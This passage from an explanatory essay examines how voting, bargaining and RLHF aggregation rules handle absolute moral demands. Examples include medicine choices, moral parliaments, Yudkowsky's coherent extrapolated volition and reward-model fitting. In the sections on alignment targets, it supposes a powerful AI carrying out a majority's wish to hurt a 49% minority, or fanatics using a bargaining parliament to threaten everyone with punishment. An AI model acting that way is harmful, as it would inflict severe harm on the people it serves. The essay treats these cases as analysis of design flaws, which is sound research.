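Suppose someone has a mild objection to the ingredient, with an M of 4, so she prefers B to A by one unit. Under a plain sum, if everyone reports honestly, people like her win only if there are at least 76 of them. But one of them could win alone by claiming a penalty above 300, or by calling her objection absolute. The others could then claim that the cheap medicine is worth a million units to them, and the result would depend on who named the biggest number. Francis Galton, who recommended the median in 1907, wanted to avoid giving "power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in Balinski and Laraki).

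Exaggerating also works under Borda counting. People with a mild objection rank B first, A second and C last, so they need 51 people to win honestly. If they pretend to consider the ingredient forbidden and move A to last place, 34 are enough. The other 66 can defeat them by pretending to think the substitute is worse than no medicine. A trimmed average makes lying harder, because 11 people have to do it together.

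If someone with a mild objection scores A at 6, below its median of 10, calling her objection absolute would not change the median. Balinski and Laraki proved that when a rule picks the score at a fixed place in the order, such as the median or the third highest, a judge can never gain by lying if she wants an option's final score to be as close as possible to the one she thinks right. No other grading rule they considered has this property.

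But voters usually care more about which option wins, and then lying can help even under the median. Suppose five people score an option at 9, 8, 6, 4 and 4, so its median is 6, and a rival option has a median of 5. The person who gave the 6 prefers the rival, which she scored at 7. If she lowers her 6 to 4, the first option's median drops to 4 and the rival wins. Lowering it to minus a million would have the same effect, so even she has no reason to call her preference absolute.

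The political scientist Jack Nagel worried that a choice of several grades would tempt voters to exaggerate for psychological reasons, even when they knew nothing about how others would vote. Balinski and Laraki reply that this hasn't happened in practice so far. They add that if many voters did exaggerate, the worst result would be the one majority rule gives.

### Limiting each person's pull

The median protects an option only if enough people score it. If five of the 100 members score the cheap medicine and three of those five are absolutists, the median is an absolutist's score. This problem is common online, where nobody can rate more than a tiny fraction of the videos or articles.

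Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, propose a direct limit on each voter's influence. Removing any one voter must change an option's score by no more than a fixed amount L, so F voters acting together can move it by at most F × L. Neither the mean nor the ordinary median meets this condition. Their *regularised median* does. It chooses the number z that minimises

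z²/(2L) + the sum of the distances between z and each voter's score.

Each voter pulls z towards her score with the same force, however far away that score is. The first term pulls z back towards zero, more strongly the further z is from zero. If only one person scores an option and gives it minus a million, the option's result is −L.

In the medicine example with k absolutists, the regularised median of A is L × (100 − 2k), capped at 10, if k is below 50. The regularised median of B is 100 × L, capped at 7.

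| Limit on each voter's pull, L | Absolutists needed for B to win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 1 |

A tighter limit makes the absolutists more powerful because it also weakens everyone else. When L is 0.01, the 97 others can raise A's total by only 0.97 and the three absolutists lower it by 0.03, leaving 0.94. B's total is 1 because all 100 people give it the highest allowed score. B wins even though most people prefer A, because the limit reduces their scores for A and B to the same number.

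Allouah and colleagues acknowledge a related trade-off in their full method, Mehestan, which puts voters' scores on a common scale and then takes regularised medians. With a smaller L, Mehestan needs more voters to guarantee that it recovers preferences everybody shares. If everyone valued three options at 10, 7 and 0, the researchers' proof would require about 889 voters per option when L is 0.1. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 options, that limit reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and improved it when some voters were malicious.

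### Changing who counts

All these thresholds are shares of the people whose scores count, so anyone who can change that set of people can change the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, surveys ways to do this, mainly for AI systems that would act on a society's combined values. The designers of a rule could count only their allies. Other people could stop rivals from voting by using violence or giving them the wrong date for the vote. Governments have used forced sterilisation to shrink some groups, and fertility policies to keep others in the majority. If AI systems counted as members of society, someone could create new voters by copying software.

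The three absolutists could win by adding people who share their view, but this is much easier under some rules than others. They would have to add eight people under the trimmed average, 46 under Borda counting and 94 under the median. They could also win by getting others excluded, which would mean removing 71 of the 97 under the trimmed average and 94 under the median.

Baum argues that a society's combined values can't determine which of these manipulations are wrong, because the manipulations change what those values are. If a rule counts everyone now alive, killing people who disagree doesn't break the rule. A group therefore needs a separate standard for who should count, and choosing a median or an average can't provide one.

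### When a lukewarm majority wins

Borda counting, the median and the trimmed average discard the size of real losses as well as exaggerated ones. Suppose the three members object to the cheap medicine because they are allergic to the ingredient and would die. If each death counts as a loss of a million units, their scores match those of absolutists with an M of a million, so all three rules still choose the cheap medicine.

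Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that under the median, a theory with more than half the credence settles the outcome, however much is at stake for the others. They suggest trimming a moderate share as a compromise. But any trimming level treats real victims and people with extreme demands alike. In a group of 100, trimming 10% ignores ten people who would die but not 11, and it gives 11 absolutists the same power as 11 victims. Sensitivity to stakes therefore conflicts with resistance to domination, because if a rule uses only people's scores and lets a minority win when its losses are large enough, the same minority can win by making an unbounded demand.

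Cederborg gives an extreme case in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). A powerful AI does what a population of billions wants, and 51% of them agree about everything. This majority thinks it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Hurting them is the Condorcet winner, so the AI would do it under any rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner.

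Suppose that, in a group of 100, a policy of hurting the minority gives each of 51 people a gain of 1 unit and each of the other 49 a loss of 1,000, while leaving everyone alone scores 0. The policy fails under a plain sum, because its total is −48,949. It passes under the median, because the middle score is 1. It fails under an average with 10% trimmed at each end, because 39 of the victims' scores remain. If there were only ten victims, it would pass under the trimmed average too.

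Cederborg explains that ordinary politics offers more protection than these rules do, because no majority can suddenly start oppressing 49% of the population without loss or risk to itself, and people who barely care won't vote for a policy that leads to civil war. The case therefore depends on a majority having the power to act without meeting resistance. A commenter on the post objected that the first highly capable AI systems will more likely follow instructions than carry out the wishes of all humanity. Cederborg replied that people might later use such a system to build one that does carry out those wishes.

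### Rights, supermajorities and lotteries

One way to protect the 49% from a majority that wants to hurt them is to give everyone rights that no vote can override. But such a right is itself an absolute demand, so whoever writes the list of rights decides which absolute demands prevail. If the three absolutists had a right not to belong to a group that uses the forbidden ingredient, they would get the substitute however large the group was.

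Cederborg argues that a general right not to be made worse off would not avoid this choice, because it would rule out every option. In a large population, anything a powerful AI did, including nothing, would make things worse for somebody.

Requiring a two-thirds majority would also stop the 51%, though it wouldn't stop a majority of 67%. But as in the town example, it would make existing harms harder to end. The group could avoid favouring its current policy by judging each option by its 67th highest score out of 100 instead of its median. Hurting the 49 would then score −1,000 and lose. But 34 absolutists, instead of 50, would be enough to defeat the cheap medicine. Judging by a still lower score would protect smaller groups of victims, but it would also let equally small groups of absolutists decide the outcome. If the group used the 100th score, which is the lowest, the rule would become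 maximin and a single absolutist could decide the outcome.

A lottery would give the majority a reason to compromise. Suppose that, unless people reach an agreement, the group draws one person's vote at random and does what that person wants. If the vote came from one of the 49, that person might choose an outcome that leaves each of the 51 ten units worse off. A member of the majority could then expect 0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 10, or −4.39 units, so she would rather agree to leave everyone alone. But if the negotiations failed, there would still be a 51% chance that the group hurt the minority.

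The lottery also gives power to anyone who wants to do great harm. Cederborg imagines a man called Bill who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. If Bill is one of 100 people and would impose a loss of 1,000 units on each of the others, his 1% chance of being drawn gives each of them an expected loss of ten units. Each would be willing to give up nearly that much to change his vote, or nearly 10,000 units if he wanted to impose a loss of a million.

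## Bargaining, vetoes and what happens without agreement

When people negotiate, what each can get depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, gives the example of two friends who want to have dinner together. One will eat only at vegan restaurants, while the other would rather eat meat but doesn't much mind. They will probably always meet at vegan restaurants, because otherwise they wouldn't meet. The meat-eater might ask to choose the bar in return.

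The *disagreement point*, the outcome if a negotiation fails, largely determines how much power an absolutist has. Depending on that outcome, one absolutist can either overrule a group of any size or have no more influence than anyone else.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash published the standard theory of bargaining in 1950. A person's gain from an agreement is its value to her minus the value to her of the disagreement point, which is the outcome if there is no deal. Among the agreements that leave nobody worse off than no deal, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the one with the highest product of everyone's gains. If one agreement gives two people gains of 4 each and another gives them 2 and 6, the first has the higher product, 16 rather than 12, although the gains total 8 in both.

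Nash proved that this is the only solution that meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, summarise:

- Rescaling one person's values doesn't change the result.
- No other agreement is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- People with the same values and the same disagreement point get the same value.
- Removing an option that would not have won doesn't change the result.

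The first condition holds because multiplying one person's values by ten multiplies every product by ten. People can therefore bargain without a shared scale for their values.

Suppose the 100 people in the medicine example get no medicine (option C) unless they all agree. Everyone values C at 0, so the gain from an option is simply its value. The cheap medicine (A) gives each of the three absolutists 10 − M, which is negative if M is above 10. They would rather have no deal, so the group can't agree on A. But Nash's theory also allows lotteries. If the group adopts A with probability q and the substitute (B) otherwise, the product of the gains is

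(7 + 3q)⁹⁷ × (7 − (M − 3)q)³.

This is highest when q = 7(100 − M) / [100(M − 3)], or at q = 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range.

| Penalty M | Chance of A |
|---|---|
| 9 | 100% |
| 11 | 78% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 100 or more | 0% |

The group chooses B with certainty once M reaches 100, the same threshold as under a plain sum. The thresholds match because B gives everyone the same gain of 7, so near B a one-unit change in anyone's gain changes the product by the same proportion. Below 100, the absolutists do better under bargaining than under a plain sum, which would choose A outright.

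### Vetoes

An absolutist won't accept a lottery that is worse for her than no medicine, so the chance of A can't exceed 7/(M − 3). If M is a million, this limit is about seven in a million, which gives her almost a veto over A even if she is one person among a billion. If the group can't use lotteries, she has a complete veto once M reaches 10.

This veto leaves each of the others 3 units worse off when there is a substitute. Without a substitute, the choice would be between the cheap medicine and nothing, and anyone with a penalty above 10 would choose nothing. One person could then leave the whole group without medicine. Under a plain sum, the three absolutists would each need a penalty above 333⅓ to do that.

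Any rule that requires everyone's consent has this effect. Like a two-thirds rule, however, it helps absolutists only if the disagreement point respects their prohibition. If the group already buys the cheap medicine and will keep buying it unless everyone agrees to change, any of the 97 others can block the substitute.

All this assumes that M is a number. If an absolutist has a true lexical ranking, her gains are pairs, so there is no product to maximise. But the requirement that nobody end up worse off than with no deal still makes sense. If C is the disagreement point, she rejects every lottery with any chance of A. B is then the best agreement left for everybody, so her veto is complete.

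### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied bargaining to moral uncertainty in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009). He imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that an action's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives small parties something to trade. In fact, the parliament always takes the action with the most votes.

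In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of happiness. The utilitarian delegates trade their influence on most issues for what matters most to them. The person might therefore live selfishly but donate part of her income to research on risks to humanity's survival.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed the proposal and gave an example that includes an absolute ban. Kira, who is choosing her dinner, has 40% credence in a theory that favours pork pie, 30% in one that favours linguine with clams, 10% in one that favours lentil curry and 20% in a ban on eating pork. The ban's delegates find the linguine and the curry equally acceptable. If they support the linguine, it beats the pork pie by 50 votes to 40. They can decide the outcome because they are free to join either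 of the other parties that oppose pork.

The three absolutists in the medicine example have no such allies. If the group were a parliament of 100 delegates, the delegates would expect a 97% chance of A and a 3% chance of B without a deal. This lottery is worth 9.91 to each of the others. Raising the chance of B would make the others worse off, and lowering it would make the absolutists worse off, so no deal can benefit everyone. If chance really settled the vote, the absolutists' influence would be proportional to their numbers. But under Bostrom's rule, A wins by 97 votes to 3, as it does under majority rule. To do better, the absolutists would need other issues on which they could trade votes.

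### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply Nash's solution directly to moral theories, without voting. They raise each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it and multiply the results. A theory with 3% credence has the same weight as three people in a group of 100. They assume that every theory ranks gambles by expected utility, which excludes lexical rankings, and say they don't know how to avoid this assumption.

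A group of people can often say what will happen if they don't agree, but moral theories don't literally negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had to choose a disagreement point. One candidate is doing nothing. Another is the *random dictator*, a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in it. A third is the *anti-utopia point*, which assigns each theory the value of its own worst option. The table shows what each would mean for the medicine example if M is at least 100. It also includes the case where the group already buys the cheap medicine.

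| Disagreement point | Nash bargaining solution |
|---|---|
| No medicine | B for certain |
| The cheap medicine | A for certain |
| Random dictator | 97% chance of A, 3% of B |
| Anti-utopia | 90% chance of A, 10% of B |

With the anti-utopia point, the size of M makes no difference once it is above 10. An absolutist's worst option is A, so her gain from a lottery is the chance of B multiplied by (M − 3). Raising M multiplies all her gains by the same factor, so the same lottery still has the highest product. If C were not on the list, the absolutists' chance of B would fall from 10% to 3%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this kind of dependence as a reason to leave out options like C, which is worse for everyone than B, when calculating the anti-utopia point.

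Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also derived a condition for a theory with little credence to win outright. This can happen if the disagreement point is terrible for the theory with most of the credence, which weakens that theory's bargaining position. In the medicine example with C as the disagreement point, a ban with 1% credence secures B for certain once M is above 300. Expected choiceworthiness has the same threshold, so any extra protection against fanaticism in this example has to come from choosing a different disagreement point. They conclude that the Nash approach resists fanaticism somewhat better than expected choiceworthiness but is "not completely immune from fanaticism".

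Another difficulty, which they call the problem of small worlds, is that the result depends on which decisions the theories bargain over together. For example, Jenny must decide both whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| Jenny's choice | Value to utilitarianism | Value to common-sense morality |
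|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over both decisions together from the anti-utopia point, each prevails on the decision where it has more at stake. Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, and both theories gain 19 units. If they bargain over each decision separately, the solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which leaves a 50% chance that she kills someone. Supporters of a prohibition can therefore protect it much better when they can offer concessions on another issue. In a group, whoever decides which issues to combine has power over the result, as in the town's votes on packages.

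In the 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The published paper (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) calls it an open question which approach is better.

### Proportional bargaining

Kaczmarek and colleagues, in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, defend bargaining with a different disagreement point. They treat moral theories as traders in a market. Each theory owns a share of the person's money equal to her credence in it, and if there is no deal, she spends each share as that theory recommends. If Jane has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming children and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens, she splits her donation 60–40.

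Proportional bargaining limits the influence of high-stakes theories. Plant imagines a donor who has almost no faith in a religion but has seen evidence that one charity converts people to it, which, according to the religion, saves them from hell. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would send all the donor's money to this charity, and Plant complains that this lets a small part of a person "bully" the rest. Under proportional bargaining, the charity gets only a tiny share because the donor has a tiny credence in the religion.

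A deal between theories is still possible when spending separately would be wasteful. In another example, Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong, which favours a contraception charity. Without a deal, half the money goes to each charity and the effects cancel out, which is worth 0 on both theories. Giving all the money to one theory's favourite charity is worth 10 on that theory and −10 on the other. Giving it all to malaria nets is worth 3 on both, so this is the Nash solution.

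To show that their theory isn't fanatical, Kaczmarek and colleagues multiply all of anti-natalism's values by ten. By Nash's first condition, this doesn't change the result, so Jane still buys nets. The calculation is right, but it doesn't test what happens when a moral theory makes a more extreme demand. Raising the penalty for the forbidden ingredient, for example, changes the value of A but not of B or C. Suppose anti-natalism's values for the fertility and contraception charities changed to −1,000 and 1,000, while its value for nets stayed at 3. Jane would then move about 11% of her money from nets to contraception. Even if these stakes grew without limit, the figure would never exceed 11.5%. Their theory does limit fanaticism here, but it does so because of its disagreement point, not because rescaling makes no difference.

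Many absolute prohibitions concern decisions that can't be split the way a donation can. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two people, and 90% credence in one that forbids it. Kaczmarek and colleagues first suggest a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals her credence in it. No deal would be better for both theories than this lottery, so the lottery stands and there is a 10% chance that she pushes him. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

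Their other suggestion is to let the theories bargain as if there will be a lottery, but then choose the option most likely to win it. Under this rule, she doesn't push the man. This protects a prohibition that has most of the credence, but someone with only 3% credence in the ban on the ingredient would buy the cheap medicine.

They also reply to the problem of small worlds, arguing that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so the bargain between the theories should cover both. It doesn't have to cover everything, because nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life. This rule is reasonable for one person but harder to apply to a group whose members disagree about what to put on the agenda.

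### An AI that acts on what humanity would want

Bargaining also features in proposals for very powerful AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do if people could reliably give it complicated goals. The AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, as far as most of them would then agree.

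One way to settle the remaining disagreements is Bostrom's parliament, with delegates for people instead of moral theories. Part of its appeal was that it would help small groups with strong moral commitments. Arbital gives the example of animal-rights activists: most people would gain little from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg showed that the same parliament would reward people who want to hurt others, just as drawing a vote at random gave power to Bill, who believed that everyone else deserved to suffer. Cederborg imagined a few fanatics who want the AI to punish everyone else as much as possible. Their delegates would vote for this punishment unless most of the other delegates agreed to vote for a lesser one, which could still be horrific if the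 AI could think of something far worse.

Yudkowsky accepted this criticism in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. Compared with nothing, the others value the best future at +1 and hell at −100. The disagreement point is therefore worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of them. A future in which the 1% used all the world's resources for their own purposes, without harming anyone, would be worth 0. That is better than −0.01, so the 99% would give up everything rather than have no deal. If hell were worth −1,000, the disagreement point would be worth −9.01, and they would even accept a certain punishment worth −9.

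These figures show the most that the 99% would concede, which is what they would lose if the 1% could make a take-it-or-leave-it demand. The Nash solution can be much milder. Suppose the 1% value the others' best future at 0, controlling all the resources at 0.5 and hell at 1. The Nash solution then gives them about 3% of the resources. They would get everything only if hell were at least 9,800 times as bad as the best future is good. But Bostrom doesn't specify which deal the delegates in his parliament will reach, and Cederborg assumes that an AI could invent extraordinarily bad outcomes.

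The fanatics gain this power only because they are willing to compromise. If they instead gave the maximum punishment lexical priority, no lesser punishment, even a certain one, could make up for a slightly smaller chance of the maximum. Their delegates would refuse every deal and vote for the maximum punishment. The other delegates would have no reason to make concessions, so the parliament would take the action with the most votes and the fanatics would get nothing.

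Proportional bargaining has a similar weakness. If 1% of the money went to one theory, and each dollar spent for it could do 100 times as much harm as a dollar spent for another theory could do good, the calculation would be the same as Yudkowsky's. This problem doesn't arise in Jane's choice between deworming and soup kitchens, because money spent for either theory can't damage what the other values.

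### Possible repairs

One proposal is to allow the AI to make only changes that leave nobody worse off than if there were no AI. The fanatics could then no longer threaten anyone with hell. But everybody would have a veto, and two people with opposite absolute demands could block every possible AI. One might consider any AI that left heretics unpunished worse than no AI, while the other might be a heretic who refused to be punished. If their objections were finite, a generous enough offer might win one of them over, but no offer could outweigh an absolute objection.

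Another option is to keep the parliament but change what the delegates expect if they don't agree. If they knew that the action with the most votes would win, a small group could no longer demand concessions. But any majority could then do as it liked, including the 51% who would mildly enjoy hurting the rest. Using the anti-utopia point would be even worse than using the random dictator. The 99% would start from hell, at −100, and the 1% from the others' best future. With Yudkowsky's figures, the Nash solution would then give the 1% all the resources.

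Cederborg proposes giving each person a say over preferences that concern them. The AI would count a preference about a man called Steve only if the preference showed concern for Steve's wellbeing or if Steve would approve of counting it. Most people would not approve of counting a wish to torture them, so the fanatics' delegates would have nothing to threaten them with. The rule applies to everyone equally and does not give everyone a veto over the whole outcome.

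It would still be hard to decide which preferences are about whom. In the medicine example, if an absolutist objects to what her neighbours swallow, they could have the AI ignore her objection, and she would lose all influence over the policy. If she objects to belonging to a group that buys the ingredient, her preference is partly about herself and might still count. The exception for concern about wellbeing is also a problem, because a fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul. Cederborg describes this kind of influence as necessary but not sufficient for a safe design.

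The Arbital page proposes a different safeguard for the case where most people turn out to be selfish. The AI would work out the wishes of the people who contributed to building it, in the same way as for everyone else, and use them to decide whether to accept or reject what humanity as a whole wanted. After a rejection, the AI would repeat the process without the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power. This would probably exclude Cederborg's fanatics, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. It could also exclude some absolutists, depending on whether forcing a prohibition on others counts as a lack of concern for them.

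### Whether such people would exist

People who want to hurt everyone else may be very rare. If they were one in a million, the disagreement point would be worse than nothing only if hell were about a million times as bad as the best future is good. If hell were only as bad as the best future is good, they would have to be half the population. Nobody knows what the ratio would be for outcomes that a superintelligent AI could create. Humans may be able to suffer much more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, but this might not be true of minds that an AI designed. Rarity is therefore good protection only if there is a limit to how bad things can get. A fanatic's power here comes from the pattern of everyone's values and not from how many people agree, as it did for the person who gained influence under variance normalisation by valuing only one option.

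Fanatics might also change their minds on reflection. Arbital's example is a man who wants revenge on the Capulets, the rival family in *Romeo and Juliet*, but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations. If a wish to punish heretics rests on a factual mistake, better information might remove it. But Cederborg's fanatics hold punishment as a basic moral principle, and nobody can tell in advance which principles would survive ideal reflection. The Arbital page considers the possibility that 90% of people would remain selfish under any reasonable version of this reflection. If even a few people still wanted to hurt others, a parliament based on a random dictator would give the most bargaining power to those who would do the most harm. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the disagreement point.

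## AI systems that learn from many people's judgements

Millions of people who disagree may use the same chatbot, so its developers have to combine their views. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of answers and the developers train the chatbot on those choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method assumes people share one standard of quality and that their disagreements are noise. When the disagreements are real, RLHF works as an aggregation rule, and absolutists' views are more likely to disappear from the result than to dominate it.

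### From pairwise choices to a score

Training typically has four steps:

1. A language model writes several answers to a question.
2. Raters each compare two of the answers and pick the better one.
3. The developers pool the choices and fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a single score.
4. They train the language model to write answers with higher scores, while keeping it fairly close to its original behaviour.

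The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answer x scores r(x) and answer y scores r(y), the probability that a rater picks x is

1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

A lead of 1 point gives x a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable.

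Suppose the 100 people in the medicine example compare three answers: A recommends the cheap medicine, B recommends the substitute and C recommends no medicine. An absolutist who compares A with B picks B, which adds one choice of B over A to the data, just as it would if she mildly disliked the ingredient. She can't record that no benefit would change her mind, and she makes the same choice whether her penalty M is 11, 11 million or absolute.

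With three absolutists, A wins 97% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, and B always beats C. The best-fitting scores are about 6.3 for A, 3.5 for B and 0 for C. These scores predict that A beats B 94.2% of the time and C 99.8% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but they average 97%, A's actual win rate. The best fit always matches each answer's average win rate, and the predicted average rises with the answer's score. The reward model therefore ranks answers by their average win rate, which is Borda counting. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds even when raters differ in ways that are missing from the reward model's inputs. B therefore needs 34 absolutists to come first, as before.

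In an idealised version of the fourth step, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e to the power of its score. If the three answers were equally likely at first, the trained chatbot would recommend A 94% of the time, B 6% and C 0.2%. Doubling the strength of the training would raise A's share to 99.6%.

Some developers first take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winners. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win, so B would need 51 absolutists. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another exception, that RLHF follows the pairwise majority if a single rater labels each pair. But the majority is then just that rater, who in the medicine example has a 3% chance of being an absolutist.

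The result also depends on which answers the language model writes. Language models often reword the same answer many times, and Halpern and colleagues explain that near-copies can change the scores of other answers. Enough rewordings of the advice to take no medicine could let three absolutists put B ahead of A, just as adding useless medicines did under Borda counting. Developers can reduce this effect by giving less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but they must then decide which answers are similar enough to count.

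### Minorities that disappear

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the more common danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps school students apply to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for university. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while low-income students lose information they badly need. Adding up how much the information matters to each user would keep it, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

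*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this kind of failure "minority erasure". It can happen before anyone fits a reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that developers sometimes remove raters whose choices are outliers. Removing them makes sense if they misunderstood the question, but an absolutist's choices may look just as unusual. The paper argues that a better aggregation rule can't by itself solve problems that begin with how developers select and instruct raters.

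Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average value such training can lose. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest average value that any chatbot could give its users, divided by the average value that the trained chatbot gives them, in the worst case. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1, and that a number β measures how reliably users pick the answer they value more. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

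(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is about 5 when β is 10.

The proof relies on a small minority that cares intensely. Suppose β is 10, and 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority nearly always picks the special answer, while the majority picks against it only 52.5% of the time because its members hardly care. Every comparison then comes out 50–50, so no method can find the special answer, even though its average value is five times that of any other.

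No value can exceed 1, so this result covers people who care a great deal but not people with unbounded demands. Comparisons provide even less information about unbounded demands.

RLHF's distortion exceeds the theoretical minimum. It is at least roughly β when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original. Gölz and colleagues proved that an alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, reaches the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in pairwise comparisons, without using scores.

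But under Nash learning, B needs 51 absolutists in the medicine example instead of 34, because when one answer beats all the others, the chatbot always gives that answer. The chatbot mixes answers only when there is no Condorcet winner. In the town where each of three proposals is absolutely unacceptable to a different 20 voters, it would recommend all three proposals 60% of the time, none of them 20% of the time, and a single one 20% of the time.

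A chatbot can also give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that extends Nash learning's guarantee for the whole population to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Someone who only wants to avoid the ingredient herself could get the substitute this way, if the developers had put her group on the list. But the absolutists in the medicine example object to the whole group's policy, so they would still object if the other 97 got the cheap medicine.

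### Averaging people's moral models

Another approach is to build a model of each person's moral views and average the models. In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed describing each participant's views as a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of pedestrians killed. The car would follow the average of these lists.

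In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse this proposal for a population with a majority and a minority, assuming that everyone within a group agrees. They treat each list of weights as an arrow of length 1. The angle between the two groups' arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 90°, they disagree on half of all possible choices, and at 180° on all of them.

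The average arrow points between the two groups' arrows, closer to the majority's. The share of disputed cases that the minority wins is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. This formula gives the following results when everyone answers truthfully.

| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 3% minority |
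|---|---|---|
| 10° | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| 90° | 25.8% | 2.0% |
| 150° | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| 170° | 4.3% | 0.2% |

The minority has less than its proportional share of influence over the average arrow's direction, and the shortfall grows as the minority and majority disagree more. When their arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority mostly shortens the average arrow and barely changes its direction.

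Because all the arrows have the same length, an enormous penalty can't dominate the average. Suppose the medicine policies have two features, their ordinary value and whether they break the prohibition. The 97 others put all their weight on the first, and absolutists with a very large M put almost all of theirs on the second. The average weights are 0.97 and −0.03, so breaking the prohibition counts as a loss of only 0.03 units of medicine. B would need 76 absolutists to win. If the designers instead measured the medicine's value on a scale from 0 to 1, B would need only 24, so the choice of units affects the result more than the absolutists' beliefs do.

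People may also answer strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its true views. Feffer and colleagues proved that if the groups reach an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the two groups' true views is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. For a 30% minority, the limit is about 155°.

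Feffer and colleagues also considered two alternatives. In their model, taking the median weight for each feature removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the views of one person chosen at random gives the minority exactly its share on average, but leaves grave decisions to chance.

### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, an ordinary reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. However, some methods that protect minorities can let them dominate.

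Their alternative sorts raters into groups by their choices and fits a separate reward model to each group. It then repeatedly trains the language model for whichever group is currently worst off. In one test, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. By the minority group's standards, the new method won 56% of the time, while ordinary training with a ten-to-one majority won 45%. By the majority group's standards, the figures were 58% and 56%, so protecting the minority did not worsen the majority's results in this test.

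However, the two groups' tastes were fairly easy to satisfy together, which is often not true of absolute demands. The method applies maximin to groups, so the three absolutists could impose the substitute on a population of any size if they formed their own group and the reward models captured everyone's values accurately. They would probably have much less power if the developers sorted everyone into only two groups, as Chakraborty and colleagues did, because the three would then belong to a larger group. Maximin also needs scores with a shared zero point, which pairwise choices can't provide.

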